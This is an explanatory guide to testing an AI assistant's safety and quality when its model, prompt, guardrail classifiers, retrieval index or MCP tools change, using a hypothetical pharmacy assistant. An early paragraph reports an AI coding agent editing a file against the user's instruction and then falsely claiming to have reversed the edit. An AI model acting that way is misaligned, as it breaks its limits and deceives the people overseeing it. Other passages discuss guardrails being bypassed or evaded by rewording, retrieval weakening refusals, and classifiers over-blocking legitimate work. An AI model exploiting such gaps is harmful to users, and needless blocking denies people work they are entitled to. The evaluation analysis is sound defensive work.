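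Anthropic's 3% figure does not provide an estimate of a change in safety either. A coding evaluation does not directly measure how often an assistant approves ibuprofen for someone on warfarin. It may even miss dangerous behavior by a coding agent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a case from September 2025 in which a user told Claude not to modify existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway and wrongly claimed to have reversed the change, and the user's live system stopped working. This happened before the 2026 changes, so they did not cause it. Functional benchmarks rarely check for such unauthorized edits, so an agent could make more of these edits while also completing more tasks.

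The mechanisms are more relevant to safety than the figures. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's assistant that she takes "the tablets my cardiologist gave me after my clot", and the assistant reasons that these are probably a blood thinner. She returns after lunch, discusses a delivery and then asks about ibuprofen. A fault like the caching bug would leave her words in the conversation but remove the assistant's conclusion. The assistant might work out the danger again at high effort but miss it at medium effort, so two changes that each cause a small loss of quality could together cause a dangerous answer.

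Lower effort can make an agent less safe in some ways and safer in others. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that effort also affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. An agent that reads less may overlook a warning, but one that checks back sooner gives its user more chances to stop a mistake, so a team has to measure both effects.

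The brevity instruction could also weaken oversight, because users of a coding agent can follow its work through the short comments it writes between tool calls. If a 25-word limit leads the agent to omit its reason for a risky command, the user has less chance to object. If one of the 2025 server faults dropped the most probable token when that token would have begun a refusal, the model could have started complying instead, although Anthropic reported no such case.

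Complaints are a less reliable warning of safety problems than of quality problems. Developers noticed the lower effort soon after the change because they use Claude Code all day and can see when a program fails. Even developers don't always notice problems quickly, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that errors in automated workflows can stay hidden until several tasks later. A pharmacy customer who gets a confident wrong answer about ibuprofen may have no reason to doubt it or complain.

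## Changing the guardrail model while the main model stays the same

A company can change what an assistant's users receive without changing the main model, which writes the replies. It can edit the system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, or replace the guardrail model. After a guardrail update, the main model can seem weaker or safer even though it hasn't changed.

### From a score to a decision

An input guardrail scores the user's request. An output guardrail scores the draft reply, usually together with the request. The guardrails that Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested give each reply *y* a score G(y) between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the reply is safe. The application compares this score with a threshold τ:

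G(y) ≥ τ: the reply passes
G(y) < τ: the guardrail intervenes

Pinneri and Louizos set the threshold at 0.5. A higher threshold makes the guardrail stricter. The table gives invented scores for four replies from the pharmacy's assistant.

| Draft reply | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with warfarin." | Yes | 0.12 | Stopped | Stopped |
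| "Plenty of people on warfarin take ibuprofen for a few days." | Yes | 0.66 | Passed | Stopped |
| "Ibuprofen can cause bleeding with warfarin, so please ask our pharmacist." | No | 0.63 | Passed | Stopped |
| "Your prescription is ready." | No | 0.97 | Passed | Passed |

No threshold stops both of the harmful replies while letting the referral through. To do that, the pharmacy would need a guardrail that scores the replies differently.

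When a reply fails, the application can block it, rewrite it or send the request to another model. Blocking it may leave a customer who asked about an overdose without help. Rewriting it keeps the conversation going but can remove a necessary warning along with the dangerous sentence. If the application reroutes the request, the answer comes from a model the pharmacy may never have tested with its prompt and documents.

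### The classifier added to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with several guardrail models, which it calls classifiers. Three days later it suspended Fable 5 because the US government had imposed export controls. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier.

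According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The announcement describes no change to Fable 5 itself.

Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic lists debugging among the uses the classifiers are not intended to block.

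Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, tested Fable 5 in June and again after its return. The table gives results from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Integration and Observability are parts of APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark.

| Test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| Observability (debugging from the data that running software records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
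| APEX-Agents (professional services tasks) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

The overall APEX-SWE score fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%, almost entirely because of lower scores on Observability tasks. Mercor names the new classifier as the biggest change, but also writes that the re-release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which attributes the loss to the model. The classifier is a more likely cause, because the loss is concentrated in debugging, where Anthropic had warned of more false alarms.

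A single score cannot separate the two explanations. If the guardrail reroutes a share *r* of the tasks, the overall score is

S = (1 − r)a + rb

where *a* is the main model's score on the tasks it keeps and *b* is the score on the rerouted tasks. A new guardrail can change *r*, and a new fallback model or scoring rule can change *b*, so S can fall while the main model stays the same.

Suppose Mercor's June run had no reroutes, and the tasks rerouted in July were of average difficulty. If every reroute counted as a failure (b = 0), rerouting 28% of the Observability tasks would explain the whole drop. If Opus 4.8 answered the rerouted tasks and solved 45.3% of them, its overall APEX-SWE average, 79% of the Observability tasks would have to be rerouted to explain the drop. Mercor does not report how many tasks were rerouted, so its scores are consistent with either case and do not rule out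 another cause.

Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, makes a similar argument about another debugging benchmark. Saxton says the classifier rerouted most of the tasks and the benchmark scored every reroute as zero. Saxton's source for this is a news report, so Mercor's results, which come from the benchmark's own publisher, are better evidence.

### Scoring blocked and rerouted requests

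The same classifier decision can produce different test results depending on how the tester reaches the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about the June tests of Fable 5, explains that Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them unless the developer had enabled a fallback model. Even in Claude Code, which rerouted automatically, a tester had to search a separate log to find out which model had answered.

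The evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 with the fallback enabled, so Opus 4.8 handled any task that Fable 5 refused (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). It did the same for the next version, Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 as an additional fallback (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). For both versions, it also calculated scores that count every rerouted task as a failure.

| Benchmark | Model | Fallback answers count | Reroutes count as failures |
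|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index hardly changed for Fable 5, but on GPQA Diamond the fallback model correctly answered almost 38% of the questions. On SRE Bench, fallback models were used in 195 of Fable 5.1's 262 tasks. The two scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it kept (42%), while the runs with a fallback solved 32 of 195 (16%). The 42% is not a fair estimate of Fable 5.1's ability on the whole benchmark, because the classifiers may have left it with the easier tasks.

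Another option is to exclude refusals from the score. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports this score alongside the usual one, which counts refusals as wrong. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 questions. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% with them excluded. Opus 4.8 scored 95.0%, so Fable 5 was much worse under the first scoring rule and slightly better under the second.

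Excluding refusals can inflate a model's score if the questions it refuses are harder than average. Difficulty explains little here, because all three comparison models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. If Fable 5 had answered every question, it would have scored between 79.7% and 97.2%, depending on how many of its answers to the 222 refused questions were right.

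A vendor's average reroute rate can be misleading for a specialized product. At launch, Anthropic put that rate at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. But Okonkwo and colleagues recorded refusals on 17.4% of MedQA and 99.4% of RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis. The pharmacy's rate could be closer to these figures than to the vendor's average because many of its customers ask about medicines.

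Software can also miscount blocks. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic returns 200, the standard code for a successful call, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A monitoring tool that counts only error codes would record the block as a success. *PeerRank · Model Evaluation* (2026), a comparison in which models grade one another, identified six blank replies from Fable 5 but still included their scores of around 1 out of 10 in its average, which even a few scores that low can noticeably distort.

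Hidden interventions are even harder to measure. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Fable 5's original safeguards deliberately weakened some answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. An evaluator would have scored those answers as if they were the model's best work. In a statement that Willison quoted, Anthropic called the decision "the wrong tradeoff". It promised to replace the hidden safeguard with visible reroutes to Opus 4.8 and to return a reason for each refusal through the API.

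### The same guardrail with a new main model

A fixed guardrail can become less effective when the main model changes, because the new model may phrase harmful replies differently. Pinneri and Louizos found that one guardrail gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave the equally harmless "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which was below the threshold.

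They also had a language model reword replies without changing their meaning, and tested six open guardrails on the rewordings. Depending on the guardrail, 36% to 75% of the replies it had confidently scored as unsafe had at least one rewording that passed. Several of these rates are exactly 50% or 75%, which suggests that few replies were in this group. Fewer than 1% of the replies confidently scored as safe had a rewording that failed.

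Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording instructions in English changed guardrails' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the study's placebo condition did. Only one guardrail caught a smaller share of harmful cases after the rewording, a drop of 1.3 points. But Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies rather than instructions, and they tested different guardrails. The pharmacy therefore has to test its own guardrail on replies from its own main model.

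The effect also depends on which guardrail is paired with which main model. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on replies from eight language models and measured how often a verdict flipped when the guardrail also saw retrieved documents. Replies from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips with Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4, but the most with GPT-oss-20B. A guardrail's results with one main model may therefore not apply to another main model.

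Suppose the pharmacy tests its assistant on 10,000 legitimate questions about medicines. The old main model drafts 100 harmful replies, most of them blunt, and the guardrail catches 90. A new main model drafts only 80 harmful replies but words them more gently, so the same guardrail catches 48. If *H* is the number of harmful drafts and *c* is the share that the guardrail catches, the number that reach customers is

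H(1 − c)

The number of harmful replies that reach customers more than triples, from 100 × 0.10 = 10 to 80 × 0.40 = 32. This happens even though the main model has improved when tested alone and the guardrail still passes its old tests, because those tests contain the old model's wording.

The pharmacy then installs a guardrail that catches 72 of the new model's 80 harmful drafts. It also stops 5% of the safe replies, up from 2%. The overall score in the table counts a question as a failure if the customer receives a harmful reply or the guardrail stops a safe one.

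| Main model | Guardrail | Harmful replies delivered | Safe replies stopped | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 10 | 198 | 97.9% |
| New | Old | 32 | 198 | 97.7% |
| New | New | 8 | 496 | 95.0% |
| Old | New | 8 | 495 | 95.0% |

The overall score barely changes when harmful replies triple, and it drops when the new guardrail reduces them. A team that tested only the first and third configurations might blame the new main model for the lower score. The last row shows that the new guardrail causes the same drop with the old model. The two components also interact, since the new guardrail prevents 24 harmful replies with the new main model but only 2 with the old one.

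With the new main model, the new guardrail blocks about 12 more safe replies for each additional harmful one it blocks. That may be acceptable if customers are sent to a pharmacist when a reply is blocked, but less so if they only get a refusal.

### What to measure

The pharmacy needs four measurements to find the cause of a change.

| Measurement | Method |
|---|---|
| Main model alone | Grade the drafts before the pharmacy's guardrail screens them |
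| Guardrail alone | Run the old and new guardrails on the same labeled requests and replies |
| Whole system | Grade what the customer finally receives |
| Blocks and reroutes | Count them separately by topic, and record which model answered |

The first measurement can't isolate the main model when the vendor runs its own guardrail. The pharmacy can turn off its own screening but not Anthropic's classifiers, so it can give only a range for the model's accuracy, as with the MedQA results.

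The guardrail's test set should include replies from both the old and the new main model. Because the replies are fixed, the pharmacy can compare the two guardrails case by case with the paired test it uses for other updates. The pharmacy should also choose the threshold again, because a score of 0.5 from the new guardrail may correspond to a different level of risk than the same score from the old one.

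Another test checks whether an output guardrail judges only the reply. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) attached the same safe reply first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. A guardrail that judges only the reply should give nearly the same verdicts both times. For one guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, the rate of "unsafe" verdicts differed by 6 percentage points. In the pharmacy, a guardrail with a stronger form of this bias could block correct emergency advice because the customer's question mentioned an overdose.

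Comparing guardrails requires knowing what share of harmful cases each one misses and what share of legitimate cases it stops. Anthropic's announcements in summer 2026 each gave a figure for only one side. For the July cybersecurity classifier, it published the 99% block rate but no figure for the extra false alarms. In August it replaced the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related reroutes, but states only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. A classifier that never intervened would cut reroutes by 100%, so the 85% figure alone doesn't show that the new classifier is better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

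The cause of a behavior change is harder to identify when a vendor updates both models together. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came out in September with adjusted safety interventions. In a test by Ruby on Rails (2026), a web development project, Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task phrased like a security report, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. The new model, the adjusted safeguards or both could explain the difference, and three attempts are too few for a firm conclusion.

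The log should also show when each block occurred and what triggered it. According to Anthropic, the classifiers for its Opus 5 models check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a leaflet in the pharmacy's index could cause a reroute. LatchBio, which tests models on biology tasks, found that on most of its benchmarks, the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median such case, the model had already run four commands. A similar block could interrupt the pharmacy's assistant after it had canceled a delivery but before it had booked the new one.

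Each fallback model creates another configuration that customers can encounter. By August, Anthropic had changed Fable 5's fallback for biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a flagged question about medicines could receive a different answer even if the pharmacy had changed nothing and Fable 5 was the same. The pharmacy should run its regression suite on the fallback model too, with the same prompt, index and tools, and rerun it whenever the vendor names a new fallback.

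## Changing the documents and tools while the model stays the same

The retrieval index and the tool set account for 377 of the pharmacy's 435 updates a year. Updating either one leaves the base model unchanged, as a guardrail update does, but also changes the text the model reads. Zhou counts document updates among the changes that can alter a regulated product's behavior without any visible change to its code.

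### What retrieved documents do to safety

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) should make a model more reliable, because the model can answer from trusted documents instead of from memory. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether it also makes models safer. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A judge model labeled the replies.

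Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe replies with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

Harmful documents explain only part of the increase. Two judge models found harmful answers in 5.3% of the retrieved sets. The table gives the share of unsafe replies for five of the models.

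| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Gemma's low rates are misleading. It also refused 22% of harmless questions when it had documents, because it was poor at finding answers in them.

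An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed safe documents and found two patterns. Some models repurposed harmless information, for example turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on escaping the police. Others added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training taught the models to refuse questions asked without documents, and that a request to summarize documents looks different enough to bypass that training.

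This explanation is plausible but untested. The prompt with documents also included an instruction to answer from them, so some of the increase may come from that instruction rather than the documents themselves.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) varied the documents more carefully. It tested five small open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions. The table shows how often each model answered the harmful questions correctly.

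| Model | No documents | Random harmless documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |

Random documents made every model safer, so longer input alone does not explain the earlier result. Three judge models rated the replies, and safe documents on the same topic clearly increased harmful replies only for Qwen. This supports An and colleagues' finding for Qwen but not as a general rule.

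The last two columns matter most for an index update because they differ mainly by one document. With random documents, models often refused because they lacked the information, not because the request was harmful. Such refusals can disappear when someone adds the missing document.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant how to sedate someone secretly, and the assistant declines because its leaflets do not cover the subject. If the content staff then add a manual on sedatives for pharmacists, the assistant may no longer refuse, even though it passed the earlier test. The regression suite should therefore record the reason for each refusal, and the pharmacy should add harmful requests to the suite that each new document could help answer.

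### A direct test of a larger index

Both studies compare conditions that the researchers set up, not two versions of one index. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) tested an actual index expansion. The smaller index contained one of seven parts of a large collection of web pages, and the larger one contained all seven. A DeepSeek model answered 400 factual questions twice with each index, using the eight best-matching documents. The model name, the prompt and the search method stayed the same.

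A judge model that did not know which index had produced an answer compared the answers' meanings. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.125% of the time. But answers from the same index also disagreed 10.875% of the time, so the disagreement associated with the update was

21.125 − 10.875 = 10.25 percentage points

Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. On 40 questions, the model gave one answer in both runs with the small index and another in both runs with the large one. For example, its answer for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer changed from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*, and its answer to a question about an actor in a television series changed from "unknown" to a correct one. For 35 of the 40 questions, neither answer matched the reference, so the change did not affect the accuracy score.

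A nightly update should have a much smaller effect. Ning's larger index had seven times as many parts, and on average only 1.2 of the eight retrieved documents stayed the same. On a second set of 200 questions, only five answers changed this consistently. The questions were trivia, and none of these three studies measured harmful replies before and after an update to the same index, so the pharmacy has to measure those with its own regression suite.

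When Ning repeated the searches on an unchanged index, they returned the same passages in the same order. If the pharmacy's search is equally repeatable, a nightly job can compare the passages found for each test question and generate new answers only where they differ, which could make the testing affordable. If the passages and all other components are unchanged, the model receives the same text as before, so the question doesn't need retesting.

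### Three kinds of index change

An index can change because of new documents, a new way of splitting or ranking text, or a new embedding model, which turns text into vectors so a search can find passages with similar meanings. To tell these causes apart, the pharmacy needs a snapshot of the old index and a fixed set of questions. For each question, it should record which passages the assistant must find and what counts as an acceptable answer.

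| Change | Keep fixed | Check of the passages | Check of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or edited documents | Splitting, ranking, embedding model | The search finds the current version and no withdrawn one | Rerun cases whose passages changed, and add cases about the new documents |
| New splitting or ranking | Documents, embedding model | The search finds the required passages, with their warnings intact | Rerun the whole suite |
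| New embedding model | Documents, splitting, ranking | The search finds at least as many required passages as before | Rerun the whole suite before switching |

When a document changes, its old text can remain in the search index beside the new. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every existing piece of a document before adding the new version. It also warns that new vectors may take seconds or minutes to become searchable, so a test that starts immediately may use the old content.

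Some products need to keep several versions of a document, for example because customers own different models of a device. *VersionRAG* (2025) introduced two sets of questions about such documents. On the software questions, a search system that tracked versions was 27 to 54 percentage points more accurate than systems that treated all the text as one collection. The pharmacy's test set should therefore include questions whose answers changed between versions of a leaflet, such as a question about a maximum dose that was lowered.

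Splitting documents into passages can cause errors even if every document is correct. Suppose a leaflet has the heading "Do not take these with warfarin" above a list that includes ibuprofen. A new splitting rule puts the heading in one passage and the list in the next. The search may still find the right leaflet, but the model receives the list of painkillers without the warning. A test that checks only the name of the retrieved document would still pass.

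A new embedding model requires a new index because vectors from different models are not comparable. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the old model encodes a warfarin leaflet as (1, 0) and a hay-fever leaflet as (0, 1). The new model reverses the two numbers, so it encodes a question about warfarin as (0, 1). If the pharmacy updates only the model that encodes questions, a search for warfarin will find the hay-fever leaflet.

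Rebuilding a very large index can take days. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) proposes an adapter that translates new question vectors into the old model's format, and reports 95% to 99% of the search quality of a full rebuild. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) objects that an adapter should have to beat the old model, since a team could keep using the old model instead.

In one test, a new embedding model raised recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first ten results, from 0.8335 to 0.8805. An adapter would need to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model, but the best of five types reached 64%. An adapter beat the old model in only one of the pairings tested, and the gain was negligible.

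The pharmacy's collection is small, so instead of using adapters it can build a second index next to the old one, test it, switch over and keep the old index in case it needs to roll back. It should test the complete index, because Zhao and colleagues found that quality measured on one million passages did not always carry over to the full 8.8 million.

Checking both passages and answers helps to locate a fault.

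| | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Required passage found | Pass | The model misread the passage, or another passage misled it |
| Required passage missing | The model probably answered from memory | The search is the likely cause |

The lower-left case deserves attention even though the customer got a good answer, because the assistant may not repeat it after the next base model update. To confirm that the new passages caused the bad answers, the pharmacy can run the model several times with the passages from the old snapshot and check whether the bad answers stop.

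### Why a tool's description affects behavior

A model receives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts, but not the tool's code. It uses this information to decide which tool to call and how. Editing a tool's description therefore works much like editing a system prompt.

Many products get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. The program that offers the tools is called the server, and the application that uses them is the client. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks up train tickets and accepted either a city's name or a station code. An update added optional price filters and a note that another tool could supply the codes. The old request would still have worked, but an agent that had previously searched for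 all trains between Beijing and Shanghai now looked up codes first and found only the trains between two particular stations. A judge model lowered its score from full marks to 5 out of 10.

### How a server announces a change

In the MCP revision of July 28, 2026, a client learns about changed tools in three steps:

1. The client opens a stream with a request called `subscriptions/listen` and sets `toolsListChanged` to true.
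2. When its tools change, the server sends the notice `notifications/tools/list_changed` on that stream. It may not send kinds of notice that the client did not request.
3. The client calls `tools/list` again and receives the new names and descriptions.

A client that never opens a stream receives no notice. The server also does not resend notices that a client missed while disconnected, so a client has to fetch the list again after reconnecting, according to Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* page. The pharmacy has to compare the new list with a saved copy to find out what changed.

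According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's tool list no longer varies from one connection to another. This helps testing because a test client should normally receive the same list as the live assistant.

Some clients ignore the notice. A user's post on the Cursor forum, *MCP*, reports that the coding tool's command-line program kept the old list until the session restarted. With such a client, the assistant could have different tool lists for two customers at the same time, depending on when their sessions began.

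### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the first versions and dropped another 22.1%. Editing descriptions and adding tools were among the most common changes. The researchers also checked remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

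To measure the effect on agents, they had a language model update 123 servers in several rounds and told it to keep the existing functions working. Each modified tool had to pass tests. The table gives average scores out of 10 on 201 tasks.

| Agent's model | Original tools | After five rounds of updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 |

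Adding a tool lowered scores by an average of 0.96 points and editing a description lowered them by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. Errors in planning and reasoning rose by about 35%, but invalid tool calls did not increase significantly, so a monitor that counted only failed calls would have missed most of the regression.

These losses may overstate the harm from updates, because the researchers wrote and selected the tasks to suit the original tools. They report a similar drop with real versions of 50 servers, but there the agents did worse with the *older* tools. Both results may simply mean that agents do best with the tools the tasks were designed for. This is still a warning for product teams, whose prompts and workflows also fit the tools they had when they wrote them.

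### Tools that change behind the same description

A tool's results can also change while its definition stays the same. Over eleven weeks, *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers. Seven tools returned responses that differed from their recorded ones, even though the researchers had pinned every version. Three of these changes appeared after the same version was reinstalled, perhaps because the installer had fetched newer versions of the tool's dependencies.

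A checksum of the definition cannot detect such changes. ProbeID instead records a tool's responses to many valid requests when a team approves it. It later replays a random selection and calculates the average disagreement

Δ = (1/m) Σ d(rᵢ, sᵢ)

where *m* is the number of requests, rᵢ is the recorded response, sᵢ is the new one, and *d* runs from 0 for identical responses to 1. Before comparing responses, it removes details such as timestamps that normally change. For tools that always give the same response to the same request, a simple check for equality works at least as well.

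In a test with an agent, some tools changed behavior without notice. The replay check reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent completed the same share of tasks with and without the check, so the completion rate would not have revealed the corruption. The check always passed two of the changed tools, because none of the recorded requests triggered their new behavior.

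Suppose the pharmacy's dispensing lookup begins to return only the last 90 days of prescriptions, while its name, description and inputs stay the same. A customer who collected a six-month supply of warfarin in the spring now appears to take no blood thinner, and the assistant tells her that ibuprofen is fine. The recorded requests must include a test customer with a prescription older than 90 days to catch this. Replaying requests that cancel or book deliveries would affect real orders, so those tools need a test account.

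### Screening an upgrade before it goes live

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, combined several checks into one screening procedure. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. Each new version of a module went through four checks:

- whether the rest of the system can still call it;
- whether existing rules cover the permissions it asks for;
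- whether it behaves much like the old version;
- whether the system can still recover if it fails.

The researchers built 18 harmless upgrades and 24 faulty ones.

| Type of upgrade | Versions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatible inputs or outputs | 6 | 6 |
| Broader permissions | 6 | 6 |
| Riskier behavior | 6 | 6 |
| Small faults close to the limits | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless | 18 | 0 |

The six faulty versions that passed came from two designs, each applied to all three modules. One design raised the rate of abnormal events by 0.04, just under the limit of 0.05. The other reduced a measure of recoverability from 0.82 to 0.76, within the tolerance. Later stages caught both designs. These stages included a shadow run, in which the new version receives live inputs but does not control the robot.

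The result of 18 out of 24 does not show how well the procedure would find unexpected faults, because the researchers designed most of the faults to violate one of the four checks. Even if the 18 harmless versions were independent, zero rejections would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 15%.

A later experiment with three sets of operating rules was less favorable. The procedure stopped every faulty version, but it also appears to have blocked 54% to 64% of the harmless upgrades. The results label this figure a "false-accept rate", which cannot be right if no faulty version got through, and the figure is used in the text as a measure of rejections.

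The robot was also simulated. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot has delays, wear and noisy sensors, and that returning a real arm to a safe position is harder than resetting a simulation. Their modules are robot controllers, so the experiment does not test how a language model reacts to a reworded description.

### Checking definitions and testing choices

In Qin and colleagues' analysis, checks of inputs, outputs and permissions alone caught half of the faulty upgrades. They are still worth running first because they are fast and give the same result every time. However, when an assistant chooses its own tools, these checks don't test those choices.

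| Check | Example of a fault it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare definitions with the approved copy | A renamed input or an edited description | Different results behind the same definition |
| Compare permissions | A lookup tool that can now cancel prescriptions | Harmful use of permissions the tool already had |
| Replay recorded requests | Prescriptions missing from the results | Changes that the recorded requests do not trigger |
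| Run the assistant on fixed requests | The wrong tool, or no call when one is needed | Situations outside the suite |

Suppose the pharmacy adds a tool called `suggest_product` with the description "Recommends a suitable painkiller for the customer's symptoms". The tool works, its inputs are valid and it can only read the product list. The team runs the assistant on 100 questions that require a referral to a pharmacist, first with the old tool list and then with the new one. The base model, prompt and index stay the same, and stand-in tools return recorded results. With the new list, the assistant recommends a product on 17 questions where it previously called the referral tool, and does the reverse on one (one-sided McNemar test, p ≈ 0.00007).

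The referral tool has not changed, so a test of that tool would pass. After a tool change, the team therefore has to rerun every case in the suite, even requests that need no tool. The team should record which tools the assistant called, in what order and with what inputs, because the assistant can take an unauthorized action and still give a harmless final answer. Here, the team could state in the new description that the tool is only for customers who take no prescription medicines, then rerun the suite.

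The pharmacy also has to keep the model from using a new tool definition with customers before this test. When a change notice arrives, the pharmacy's application should save the new tool list for testing and keep giving the model the approved one. If the server no longer accepts the old calls, the application should send questions that depend on the changed tool to a pharmacist until the new list passes the test.

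## Choosing which combinations of versions to test

A new tool list is easiest to test while the other four components stay fixed, but some faults appear only when two new versions run together, much as OpenAI suspected that its changes to GPT-4o caused sycophancy only in combination. The pharmacy can't rule out such faults by testing every combination. Over one year, its schedule produces 365 versions of the index, 52 of the system prompt, 12 of the tool set, 4 of the guardrail model and 2 of the base model. The number of possible configurations is

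365 × 52 × 12 × 4 × 2 = 1,822,080

Testing every combination would cost about $73 million, at $40 per run of the regression suite. Very few combinations ever reach a customer. If the pharmacy makes its 435 updates one at a time and never reverses any, it uses only 436 combinations in the year, including the first.

### Configurations that can reach customers

| Configuration | Example | Reason to test it |
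|---|---|---|
| Current | The versions customers use today | It is the baseline for every comparison |
| Next | The current versions plus the updates awaiting release | Customers will get it if it passes |
| Rollback target | The old base model with everything else up to date | The team may need it in an emergency |
| Mixture during a partial rollout | The new prompt with the old guardrail | Some customers get it while the rollout lasts |

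Rollback targets are easy to overlook. Suppose the pharmacy adopts a new base model in January and withdraws it in March. The system prompt has changed about nine times since January, so the old model would run with a prompt it was never tested with. Restoring the complete January configuration would avoid this, but it would also bring back outdated leaflets.

Overlapping rollouts give some customers a mix of old and new versions. If the pharmacy gives a new prompt to a random 10% of customers and separately gives a new guardrail to a random 20%, then 72% of customers get neither, 8% get only the prompt, 18% get only the guardrail and 2% get both. Five overlapping rollouts would create 32 configurations. The pharmacy can avoid most of them by giving each customer either all the old versions or all the new ones.

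That still leaves the question of which of the 32 to test when all five components have an update waiting.

### Covering every pair

A set of test runs has t-way coverage if, for every group of *t* components, every combination of their versions appears in at least one run. A covering array is a list of configurations with this property. With *k* components and *v* versions of each, the number of combinations to cover is

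C(k, t) × vᵗ

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* components out of *k*. For pairs among five components with two versions each, this is 10 × 4 = 40.

Each run can be written as five digits, one each for the base model, system prompt, index, tools and guardrail, with 0 for an old version and 1 for a new one. Changing one component at a time takes six runs: 00000, 10000, 01000, 00100, 00010 and 00001. These runs cover three of the four version combinations for each pair of components, or 30 of 40 in total, but never test two new versions together.

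A different set of six runs covers all 40:

| Run | Pairs of new versions that run together |
|---|---|
| 00000 | None |
| 01110 | Prompt–index, prompt–tools, index–tools |
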